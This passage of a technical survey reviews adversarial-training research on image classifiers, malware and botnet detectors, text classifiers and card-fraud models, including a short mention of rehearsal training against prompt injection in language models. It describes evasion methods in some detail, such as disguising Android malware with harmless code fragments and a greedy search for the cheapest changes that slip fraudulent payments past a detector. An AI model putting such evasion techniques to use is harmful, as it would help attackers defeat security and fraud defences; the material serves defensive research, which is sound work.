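| L∞ only | 86.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All four attacks, average | 86.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four attacks, worst case | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| PAT, AlexNet, smaller limit and variation penalty | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 |

PAT equals or beats worst-case training on the attacks that worst-case training used, in about a quarter of the time, but the AlexNet version loses 12 points of clean accuracy. Adding the variation penalty at the smaller limit gives the best compromise in the table. PAT also provides less protection against individual attacks. Against L∞ attacks, the two PAT networks score 30.2% and 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for L∞ training.

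On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT reached 32.5% accuracy against a union of five attacks, while the best network trained on a single attack reached 12.3%. Clean accuracy was 72.6% for PAT, 75.3% for that single-attack network and 89.1% for an undefended one.

PAT never trains on these attacks directly, but Dai and colleagues note that the LPIPS set contains a large part of them, so they aren't unforeseen in that paper's sense. The results are better evidence for choosing a broad, well-shaped allowed set than for protection outside it. Visible changes, such as a bright patch stuck onto an object, are outside the LPIPS set, and an attacker may not care whether people notice them.

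### Updating a model when a new attack appears

Attackers also gain new techniques after a model is in use. *REPLICANT* (2026) withheld some program-editing techniques from the training of malware detectors, then gave them back to the attacker in stages. The detectors became less robust as the attacker gained techniques. A defender who learns of a new attack can retrain from scratch on the old and new attacks together or continue training the existing model.

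Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied the second option in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). They wanted a model to have some robustness to a new attack from the start and good robustness after a short grace period. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks for 100 epochs, then introduced StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks one at a time, with ten more epochs of training for each.

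Training only on the newest attack made the network less robust to earlier ones. Training on StAdv lowered its accuracy against L2 attacks from 69.70% to 45.45%. Training on L∞ attacks then lowered its accuracy against StAdv from 54.50% to 11.17%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that training on one attack after another reduced the sum of the robust accuracies.

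Dai and colleagues compared this with two ways of rehearsing old attacks. One trains on the worst of all known attacks for each image. The other, adapted from Croce and Hein, uses one known attack per batch and picks the attacks that currently do most damage more often. They also tested a penalty on the distance between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, which resembles variation regularisation. After all three updates, the results were:

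| Each update trains on | Clean accuracy (%) | StAdv (%) | L∞ (%) | Union of four (%) | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new attack only | 90.41 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 2.49 | 3.11 |
| The worst known attack | 83.64 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 36.02 | 8.45 |
| One known attack per batch | 86.64 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 29.44 | 2.34 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.62 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

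Rehearsal prevents most of the forgetting, but lowers clean accuracy by three to seven points compared with training on the new attack alone. Worst-case training from scratch on all four attacks reached a slightly higher union accuracy, 37.44%, with 84.3% clean accuracy, and took 61 hours. The penalised network took 27 hours, including its initial training.

That total is no lower than for updates on the worst known attack, because the penalty raises the initial training time from about 9 to 17 hours. However, the penalty makes later updates faster and the network more robust before them. After training on L2 attacks alone, the network was 48.23% accurate against StAdv with the penalty and 2.08% without it, while its clean accuracy was less than two percentage points lower with the penalty. On CIFAR-100 and on ten ImageNet classes, training from scratch gave better results than updating.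 Updating also requires the defender to discover the new attack and be able to reproduce it.

In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) try to limit forgetting by leaving most of a network unchanged. They add small trainable modules and, for each new attack, a router that decides how to combine them. After a sequence of five attacks on ImageNet, their network had 70.34% clean accuracy, compared with 49.33% for plain updating, and their method trained only 58,000 parameters. The network's accuracy was 68.56% against FGSM and 68.49% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally much stronger than FGSM, so the similar scores suggest that the test images were made in advance rather than against the finished network. If so, the results show that the network retains accuracy on old attack images, but provide little evidence of how it would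 perform against an attacker who can search for new ones.

Most tests of continual defences have also used short sequences of attacks. *SHIELD* (2025) notes that AIR, an early method of this kind, was tested on only two or three attacks in sequence.

Developers of language models have begun to use rehearsal against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. *COPA* (2026) stores earlier attacks and, before training on each new kind, remeasures how reliably the model prefers a safe response to each stored attack. It then rehearses the attacks with the weakest results most often, while keeping a balance between types, because a model can lose its resistance to an old attack long after acquiring it.

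## 2019 to 2026: cheap simulated attacks against real ones in malware, text and network traffic

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually set each pixel to any value, so they could make the changes that PGD finds. But a malware author can change the numbers a detector reads only by editing a working program. Many defenders still train on PGD's output because attacks that produce working programs are slow to run and hard to build.

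### From numbers back to programs

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the difficulty formally. Let z be a program and φ the function that turns it into a list of numbers, x = φ(z). The feature space contains the lists, and the problem space contains the programs themselves. PGD searches the feature space for a change δ that makes the detector accept x + δ. The attacker then needs a program whose features are exactly x + δ, but there is usually no way to compute one. Different programs can share the same features, and some lists match no program.

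Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from network traffic, where a detector uses the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. Suppose a computer sends 5,000 bytes over 10 connections, or 500 bytes per connection. PGD might change these three numbers to 4,800, 12 and 490. But 12 connections of 490 bytes make 5,880 bytes, not 4,800, so no real traffic could have these values.

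A feasible attack edits the object itself through a series of transformations T. Pierazzi's team lists four requirements for such an attack. The attacker must be able to carry out the edits automatically, the program must keep its malicious function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edits must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these requirements usually alters other features too. An attacker who adds a call to a library function, for instance, must also supply valid arguments and import whatever the call depends on. The edited program's features are therefore

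$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

where η contains the side effects. These can make the program look more malicious or less, and the attacker generally can't work them out in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a feasible attack on a program exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real programs obey, but the reverse does not hold. By the inclusion rule, training on infeasible attacks can still work in principle if the attacks used in training cover everything real edits can do to the features. Including feature lists that no real program could have only adds computation and perhaps lowers clean accuracy. Gaps in coverage are likely if the defender trains with the small perturbation limits used for images, because a malware author can add a lot of harmless code without breaking the program.

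### Three domains and seven datasets

Dyrmishi's team tested how well infeasible training protects against feasible attacks in text classification, botnet detection and Windows malware detection. The average times to generate one attacked example were:

| Domain | Infeasible attack | Seconds | Feasible attack | Seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | PWWS | 0.57 | 3.8 |
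| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | TextFooler | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | FENCE | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | AIMED | 45.3 | 22,650 |

The malware experiments used 1,500 attacked programs for retraining. At these speeds, PGD would take three seconds to produce that many and AIMED about 19 hours. For text, the time saved hardly justifies a weaker defence.

*Text.* DeepWordBug replaces characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's, which is why Dyrmishi and colleagues class the misspellings as unrealistic. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for one pass on clean text and four on attacked text. The accuracies in per cent were:

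| Dataset | Trained on | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | Clean text | 83.68 | 5.49 | 12.22 |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.40 | 9.34 | 19.57 |
| | TextFooler | 80.49 | 17.72 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | Clean text | 81.04 | 11.56 | 18.45 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.11 | 19.20 | 28.01 |
| | TextFooler | 78.47 | 43.21 | 44.95 |
| AG News (news topics) | Clean text | 89.60 | 16.07 | 32.37 |
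| | DeepWordBug | 89.80 | 17.29 | 39.87 |
| | TextFooler | 89.90 | 26.14 | 45.72 |

PWWS is the fairer test because neither kind of hardened model trained on it. Against PWWS, training on misspellings produced between a third and slightly more than half of the improvement from training on TextFooler. Extending the misspelling training from 5 to 20 passes did not close the gap. Even the models trained on TextFooler were wrong on more than half of the attacked texts.

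A botnet is a network of hijacked computers whose operator wants detectors to mistake its traffic for normal traffic. The FENCE attack follows the gradient as PGD does, but when it changes one feature, it adjusts related ones to keep them consistent. All of its examples satisfied the known constraints on traffic, and none of PGD's did. Before adversarial training, the detectors for the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets caught 0%, 84.85% and 70.84% of the traffic disguised by FENCE. After adversarial training on either PGD or FENCE, all three caught 100%.

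PGD training also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the Virut detector scored 79.96 without hardening, 78.75 after PGD training and 71.91 after FENCE training. The Rbot detector scored only 63.52 to begin with, so its perfect record against FENCE is of limited use.

*Malware.* AIMED edits Windows programs with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the promising ones, and runs each result in a sandbox to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared it with PGD and with MoEvA2, another genetic algorithm, which works on the features. They ran MoEvA2 with and without rules about which combinations of features can occur. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and they retrained it once on each set of attacked examples:

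| Retrained on | Examples obeying the known rules (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AIMED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | n/a | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 0 | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2 | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100 | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 100 | 91.20 | 95.24 |

Only retraining on AIMED's examples helped. Making examples obey the known rules made no difference, and MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED. MoEvA2's examples changed only a few features, mostly the frequencies of different bytes, while AIMED's also changed the features that record which system functions a program imports. Using 6,000 infeasible examples instead of 1,500 did not help.

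### Direction and aggressiveness

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by how closely the infeasible attack resembles the feasible one. They measure resemblance in direction by the cosine between the two attacks' changes to the same input, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also define an attack's *aggressiveness* as

$$\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

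where D is ordinary straight-line distance, x̂ is the attacked version of input x, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. For malware, an aggressiveness of 1 means that the attack moved the program as far as the nearest harmless one. For text, they measured distances in the model's last hidden layer. The averages were:

| Dataset | Cosine | Aggressiveness, infeasible | Aggressiveness, feasible | Protection from infeasible training |
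|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware (PGD and AIMED) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

How closely the two attacks resemble each other distinguishes malware from the other two domains, but it doesn't explain why training on infeasible examples protected the Neris botnet detector fully and the text models only in part. The two text attacks match each other at least as well in direction as the two Neris attacks do, and far better in aggressiveness. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive because the scores differ by at most 0.41, but FENCE moved its examples about four times as far as PGD did on Neris and Virut.

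They also offer an explanation for each domain. TextFooler's examples spread more widely through the language model's internal space than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews but only 6% for inoffensive tweets. In the Neris traffic, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and the domains differ in many other ways. The botnet detectors were neural networks trained on fresh attacks throughout, while the malware detector was a random forest retrained once. A random forest has no gradient, so they ran PGD against a separate neural network trained on the same programs. With only three domains, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

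The inclusion rule is a simpler explanation of the botnet result. In training, PGD and FENCE had the same L2 budget of 12. Every consistent change within that budget lies inside PGD's ball, so PGD training covers FENCE if the test used the same budget and the search was thorough. In malware, AIMED moved programs far beyond the distances that PGD reached, and raising PGD's budget above 0.1 did not make its largest changes any larger. In text, a set of misspellings contains hardly any synonyms. This explanation also has a gap, because the botnet experiments used a version of PGD that stops as soon as it fools the detector, without looking for the worst change. A better test would use one domain, one model and one training method, and vary only the direction and size of the infeasible changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest building attacks of this kind to imitate feasible ones with less computation.

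The botnet result of 100% also depends on FENCE being a strong attack. The test gave it 100 steps, compared with 5 in training, which is a reasonable precaution. But FENCE relies on gradients, so gradient masking could cause it to miss weaknesses, and Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only the malware detector with MoEvA2, which needs no gradients. The paper's closing discussion gives the best botnet result as 99.70%, not 100%. Either figure is good evidence that the detector resists FENCE but weaker evidence that it would resist botnet operators.

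### Retraining Android detectors

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for Android malware and reported a gap of up to 96 percentage points between the two kinds of retraining. They tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Drebin records whether an app contains each item on a long list that includes permissions, system calls and network addresses. MaMaDroid records how often one part of the app's code calls another.

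Their feasible attacks edited real apps. Against Drebin, they encoded suspicious calls, encrypted text in the code, or hid the app's permission requests behind a different tag. Against MaMaDroid, they moved code from one part of the app to another. The two infeasible attacks changed features at random or by a greedy search, which alters one feature at a time and keeps changes that make the app look more harmless. The researchers retrained each detector repeatedly on attacked versions of 40 malicious apps, then attacked 100 others. The numbers of those 100 that the detectors caught include:

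| Detector and feasible attack | Original | Retrained on the same attack | Retrained on greedy search | Retrained on random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, encodes calls | 65 | 90 | 80 | 69 |
| Drebin, encrypts text | 80 | 92 | 78 | 85 |
| Drebin, hides permissions | 42 | 88 | 53 | 55 |
| Drebin as a neural network, hides permissions | 61 | 88 | 50 | 62 |
| MaMaDroid, moves code at random | 0 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
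| MaMaDroid, moves code using statistics | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The 96-point gap comes from the last row alone. For the original Drebin, retraining on the better of the two infeasible attacks came within 7 to 33 points of retraining on the real one, depending on the attack. With only 100 test apps, differences of a few points mean little, but the neural version fell from 61 to 50 after retraining on greedy search, which suggests that infeasible examples can do harm.

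The training examples in the MaMaDroid experiment were nothing like the real attack, which explains the result. Moving code transfers large values from some features to others, while the greedy search adjusted single features in steps of 0.01. Neither infeasible attack was PGD, and neither was designed around the structure of the features. The experiment therefore shows that these two simulations failed, but it doesn't establish that infeasible training fails in general.

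Retraining on a feasible attack helped against some other feasible attacks, mainly those that edited the same part of the app. A feasible training attack can therefore be as poor a choice as an infeasible one. For the original Drebin, training on the attack that hides every permission request raised detection by 42 points against a variant that hides a random selection of them. Training on encrypted text did not improve detection of that variant. For the neural version of Drebin, training on either of the attacks that alter the code lowered detection of hidden permissions by 7 points.

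A more recent Android detector trained only on feature changes did very well against real edits. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) trained neural networks on changes to Drebin's features, but restricted those changes because an app often needs the items it already has, while extra ones are harmless. The system passes each app through a strongly hardened network, then a weaker one, then the first again, and uses the decision of whichever first meets a set condition. When an attacker in a competition benchmark edited real apps, altering up to 100 features, the system's detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%. Drebin's fell from 77.3% to 3.8%, and that of SecSVM, a linear detector with evenly spread weights, fell from 75.4% to 11.7%.

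That attacker knew neither the model nor its features. A different attacker, who knew the features and could see the detector's scores, changed up to 100 features directly and cut the detection rate to 19.9%. The detector may therefore have done well against real edits largely because the attacker knew so little. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also combined several defences, so we can't tell how much the adversarial training contributed to that result, though it clearly helped in separate tests on features.

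### Learning to edit programs

A defender can also restrict the attack to possible edits from the start, rather than correcting PGD's output afterwards, and let it learn which ones work. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. The paper's system, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. At each step the agent chooses the type of edit, the part of the report to change and the text to insert. It can add entries of any kind and replace most of them, but it can't delete any, because that would require rewriting the malware's source code.

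AutoRobust edits the reports directly instead of building the programs. A full training session would have taken about seven years if every edited program had been run for 150 seconds, while editing reports took 45 hours. Defenders can do this because they only need features that a real program could have, whereas an attacker needs the program itself. But the method depends on the list of possible edits being right, and the researchers checked it by hand on only a few running programs.

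After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch to attack each model on programs it had not seen. For the model that separates malware from harmless software, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.0 | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| Gradient-based attacks | 99.1 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
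| AutoRobust | 99.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these budgets are generous. The gradient-based training was nearly useless. The new agent is a fairer test than old attack examples would be, but it had the same list of edits and learned the same way as the agent used in training. AutoRobust's results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker with other edits. The paper includes a theorem that a model resists a set of edits with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p, which is close to a definition. No trained agent is certain to be the best possible attacker, so an attack success rate of 0% is strong evidence of robustness to those edits but not a guarantee.

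*REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, includes the missing tests. Its attacker disguises Android malware by inserting code fragments taken from harmless apps. One version learns by reinforcement which fragment to add next. The other, based on the attack of Pierazzi's team, is greedy and picks fragments according to how much each lowers the detector's score. The researchers hardened seven detectors with each attack for 15 rounds, then tested them against both, with full access to the detector. All the attackers had the same fragments, so only the search differed. The average success rates in per cent were:

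| Hardened on | Learned attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Greedy attack | 62.4 | 35.6 |

On average, training on the greedy attack gave much less protection than training on the learned one, even against the greedy attack itself, but results varied widely between detectors. A random forest trained on the greedy attack let through 7.8% of greedy attacks but 77.4% of learned ones. For two of the neural detectors, training on the greedy attack protected slightly better against that attack than training on the learned one did. One of these two still let through 51.2% of greedy attacks after training on the learned attack.

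*REPLICANT* attributes the advantage of training on the learning agent's attacks to variety. The greedy attack keeps reusing a small group of fragments, whereas the agent tries many combinations, and the defender trains on every successful one. This is plausible, but the two methods also collect their examples differently, so variety may not be the only cause. As with one-step training on images, a detector can resist a feasible attack and still fail against a better search over the same changes. It would therefore be worth testing the PGD-trained botnet detectors against a more thorough attack. AutoRobust and the Android attack don't show how those detectors would perform, because both target malware.

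The learned training lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use. Greedy training lowered it to 77.3. Over three years, as apps changed and all the detectors became much worse, both kinds of training raised the average slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5 with learned training and to 27.8 with greedy training.

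In the test that withheld some editing techniques from training, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the fragments. When the attacker had the same half, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on it and 49.5% against those trained on the greedy attack. When the attacker had all the fragments, those rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. Nearly all of the protection disappeared, even though the new fragments were also pieces of harmless apps and were inserted in the same way. A defender who trains on feasible attacks still needs to know roughly which edits the attacker can make.

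The detectors also need updates as ordinary apps change, and the updates can undo the hardening. Monthly retraining on 400 new apps raised the hardened detectors' three-year F1 score from 29.5 to 47.9, but also raised the learned attack's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the attack's success rate at 0.6% and gave an F1 score of 49.0. The attacker's strategy stayed fixed in these tests, which probably makes the updated detectors look safer than they are. Against the hardened detectors before any updates, the fixed attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time, while newly trained attackers succeeded 9.9% of the time.

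## 2022: how cost-bounded and utility-bounded training work

A malware author can make only edits that leave the program working, while a fraudster can change almost anything about a payment but has to pay to do it. Kireev and colleagues included these costs, and the attacker's gains, in adversarial training. They released their paper in 2022 and presented it in 2023 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. They work with tabular data, where each example is a row of values with separate meanings, such as an amount, a country and a device type.

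### Why similarity is a poor limit

For images, a small Lp budget makes a change hard to notice and likely to leave the picture showing the same thing. Neither purpose applies well to tabular data. In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues take a fraudulent $267 payment made with a Visa card, an epfl.ch email address and Italy as the billing country. They change the card to MasterCard, the email domain to gmail.com and the country to the UK. It is hard to say whether that change is noticeable, and the fraudster has no reason to care, because the bank sees only the altered version.

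Distance also doesn't reflect differences in price. Models often read categories through one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own entry, set to 1 if the value applies and 0 if it doesn't. With two card types, Visa is (1, 0) and MasterCard is (0, 1). Every switch between categories is then the same size, so replacing an Android phone with an iPhone counts as much as replacing a Visa card with a MasterCard.

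In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested fraud detectors with an attack that could change each encoded value by at most 0.1. They note that such attacks can produce a card that is "partly Visa and partly Mastercard". In one version of the test, they prevented this by resetting each card field to its largest entry after every step. But a change of 0.1 is too small for another entry to overtake the original, so the reset always restores the original card. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a stress test and want future work to use budgets based on money and profit.

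A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature differs, but the applicant is now a worse risk and the lender would be right to refuse the loan.

Kireev and colleagues require only that the altered example be possible and that the attacker can afford it, not that it keep its true label. Omitting that requirement is reasonable for fraud, where a disguise never changes the label, but less clearly right for loans. An applicant who forges a payslip is as risky as before, but one who really earns more may be less risky, and training would still treat the original label as correct.

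Some earlier defences for decision trees set a separate limit for each feature. Kireev and colleagues object that such limits ignore the total cost, because a fraudster who can afford any one of three changes may not be able to afford all three.

### A fixed budget and a required profit

Let F(x, y) be the set of feasible altered versions of an example x with label y, and c(x, x′) the cost of turning x into x′. A cost-bounded attacker solves

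$$\max_{x'\in F(x,y)}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

where f is the classifier and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. Lowd and Meek's attacker of 2005 looked for the cheapest evasion, but this attacker accepts any evasion within the budget. That gives the problem the same form as the inner half of the min-max problem, with a price limit in place of a distance limit, so the defender can substitute the usual loss for the bracket and reuse the tools of adversarial training.

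A utility-bounded attacker also considers what success brings in. If g(x′) is the gain from a successful attack, its utility is the profit

$$u(x')=g(x')-c(x,x')$$

and the attacker goes ahead only if u(x′) ≥ τ, where the margin τ is the least acceptable profit. If the attacker can't change the gain, then g(x′) = g(x), and rearranging the condition gives

$$c(x,x')\le\varepsilon(x)=g(x)-\tau$$

The utility-bounded attacker is a cost-bounded attacker with a separate budget for each example. This is Dalvi's 2004 rule with gains that differ between examples.

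Kireev and colleagues also considered an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget, which neither the cost-bounded nor the utility-bounded attacker does. In preliminary experiments, the results differed only marginally from the cost-bounded ones. That makes sense, because this attacker still has the same 30 dollars to spend on a 40-dollar payment as on a 4,000-dollar one.

### The card-fraud example

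Their main example uses IEEECIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent. The fraudster can change three features: the type of device for 0.10 dollars, the email domain for 0.20 dollars and the type of card for 20 dollars. The gain is the amount of the payment. All three changes together cost 20.30 dollars, so the affordable changes are:

| Payment | Budget ε = 10 | Budget ε = 30 | Margin τ = 0 | Margin τ = 50 |
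|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dollars | Device, email | All three | Device, email | None |
| 60 dollars | Device, email | All three | All three | Device, email |
| 200 dollars | Device, email | All three | All three | All three |

With a budget of 10 dollars, the fraudster can never afford a new card, even for a 200-dollar payment, where changing all three features would leave a profit of 179.70 dollars. With a budget of 30 dollars, the fraudster can afford every change on every payment, including the 15-dollar one, where making all three would lose 5.30 dollars.

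Kireev and colleagues trained cost-bounded defences with budgets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 dollars. The first three budgets are the same to a real fraudster, because each covers only the two cheap changes. A budget of 30 dollars and a margin of zero are also nearly the same, since they differ only for payments under 20.30 dollars.

With a larger margin τ, the defender assumes a more demanding attacker and leaves more payments unprotected. With τ = 200, a 200-dollar payment gets a budget of zero and the model trains on it unaltered, but a fraudster who accepts any profit would still attack it. The defender has to guess τ, just as a cost-bounded defender has to guess ε.

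### The attack: a greedy search through possible payments

A search for what a fraudster could do has to stay among payments that could exist. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, had already turned this into a search through a graph, where each node is a feasible example and each link is a change the attacker can make at some cost. Standard algorithms can then find an evasion with provably the lowest cost, but the graph may be enormous. For a toy detector of Twitter bots with only two features, they calculate that visiting every node could take 36 years at a nanosecond each. Some algorithms can avoid visiting every node if they have a good lower bound on the remaining cost, which is easy to compute for linear models but harder for others.

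Kireev and colleagues gave up the guarantee in return for speed. Their attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original payment.
2. List all feasible payments that differ from the current one in a single feature, and discard any whose total cost exceeds the budget.
3. Give each remaining candidate t a score, compared with the current payment v:

$$\frac{f(t)-f(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

4. Move to the candidate with the highest score.
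5. Stop if the model now accepts the payment. Otherwise repeat from the second step, and give up when there are no candidates left.

Here f is the model's confidence in the class the attacker wants, so the score is the confidence gained per dollar. The same procedure works for both kinds of attacker, with a budget of ε for the cost-bounded one and g(x) − τ for the utility-bounded one. The search moves numeric features along a grid of allowed values. With a coarser grid, it runs faster but may miss cheap attacks.

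Suppose a detector is 20% confident that a fraudulent payment is legitimate, and accepts payments above 50%. Changing the device costs 10 cents and would raise the confidence to 22%. Changing the email domain costs 20 cents and would raise it to 35%, and changing the card costs 20 dollars and would raise it to 60%. The search picks the change with the largest gain per dollar, so it starts with the email domain, which gains 75 percentage points per dollar, compared with 20 for the device and 2 for the card. If the device would then add three points and the card 35, the search changes the device second and the card last. The three changes cost 20.30 dollars in total, although changing only the card would have worked for 20. With a budget of 10 dollars, the search can't change the card, so it fails after the two cheaper changes, with the confidence at 38%.

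Small overpayments like this were typical. Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with an exhaustive one that always finds the cheapest evasion. The median greedy attack cost the same as the cheapest one, and the average cost 1.8 times as much. A few cost over 100 times as much, which is about what a fraudster would overpay by buying a card when a new email address was enough.

They tested the attack on three kinds of model: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network for tables. On the card data, it succeeded on average 45.3% of the time with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with $30, so the two changes that cost cents account for most of the successes. When the budget equaled the amount of each payment, the rate was 56.2%, almost the same as with $30, as expected from the price list.

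The success rate was twelve points higher with no budget limit (68.2%) than with a 30-dollar limit, although 30 dollars already buys every change on the list. Versions of the search that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one did no better without a limit than with 30 dollars. The increase must come from something other than the larger budget, perhaps a difference in how the researchers ran that test.

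An adapted PGD attack with up to 1,000 steps succeeded less often against TabNet than the greedy search did, and its successful attacks cost more. PGD also needs gradients, so it can't attack decision trees, while the greedy search needs only the model's scores.

The greedy search is too slow for training because it takes between one and ten seconds per example. Kireev and colleagues trained for 400 passes on the card data. If a defender with 100,000 training examples recomputed every attack in each of 400 passes, the search would take between 15 months and 13 years on a single machine. Kireev and colleagues therefore needed a faster attack for training.

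### The training attack

PGD moves through a continuous space, but card types are discrete, so Kireev and colleagues replaced the real set of affordable payments with a larger, continuous one.

They first encode every payment as a list of numbers. Categories become one-hot entries, and most numeric features stay as they are.

The second part is a relaxed cost, which also puts a price on points between real values. If mᵢ is the price of the cheapest possible change to categorical feature i, and x̄ is the encoded version of x, the relaxed cost is

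$$\bar{c}(\bar{x},\bar{x}')=\sum_{i\ \text{categorical}} m_i\cdot\tfrac12\,\|\bar{x}_i-\bar{x}'_i\|_1+\sum_{j\ \text{numeric}} c_j^{\pm}\,|\bar{x}_j-\bar{x}'_j|$$

The factor of one half is needed because a switch subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another, giving it an L1 norm of 2. With the factor, a full change of card still costs 20 dollars in the relaxed space. For a numeric feature, c± is the price per unit of change, which can differ for increases and decreases.

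By design, the relaxed cost of a real change never exceeds its true cost. Every attack the fraudster can afford therefore stays inside the relaxed set, as the inclusion rule requires.

Once the direction of each change is fixed, the points within budget form a weighted L1 ball:

$$\Big\{\delta:\ \sum_i w_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Each weight wᵢ is the price of changing entry i by one unit, so this is Lowd and Meek's cost function with a ceiling on it. Perez, Ament and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball*, give fast ways to find the nearest point in such a ball. The nearest point has the form

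$$\delta_i^{*}=\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda w_i,\ 0)$$

where λ is the one value that brings the total cost down to exactly ε. An algorithm can find it by sorting the entries by |δᵢ|/wᵢ, which shows which of them will shrink to zero.

Suppose the budget is 10 dollars and PGD has added 1.5 to the MasterCard entry and 1 to the gmail.com entry. The weights are 10 and 0.1, half the prices, so these changes cost 15.10 dollars. The projection sets λ to about 0.051 and lowers the MasterCard entry to 0.99 but the gmail.com entry only to 0.995, because it subtracts more from entries that cost more.

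Training then uses PGD as usual, with this projection after each step. The attack starts from the unaltered payment and takes n steps, each with a total length of 2ε/n. Kireev and colleagues used 20 steps.

Utility-bounded training differs only in the size of the ball, which is g(x) − τ for each payment, or zero if that is negative.

### What ten simulated dollars can buy

In the relaxed space, an attacker with 10 dollars can switch halfway from Visa to MasterCard. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) has an L1 size of 1, so it costs 20 × ½ × 1 = 10 dollars. Training with ε = 10 therefore exposes the model to a card that is half Visa and half MasterCard, which teaches it to rely less on the card type, even though a real fraudster with that budget couldn't change it. Nor could a real fraudster switch cards with 1 or 3 dollars, but in the relaxed space those budgets allow 5% and 15% of a switch.

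The published formulas don't require the entries of a field to add up to 1, so for the same 10 dollars the simulated attacker can also move from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a card that is both fully Visa and fully MasterCard. It can change the cheap features even more. At 0.10 dollars per switch, 10 dollars pays for a total change of 200 in the device entries, while a real switch is a change of 2. PGD's 20 steps of length 1 limit the total change to 20, but that could still be ten times the change in a real switch.

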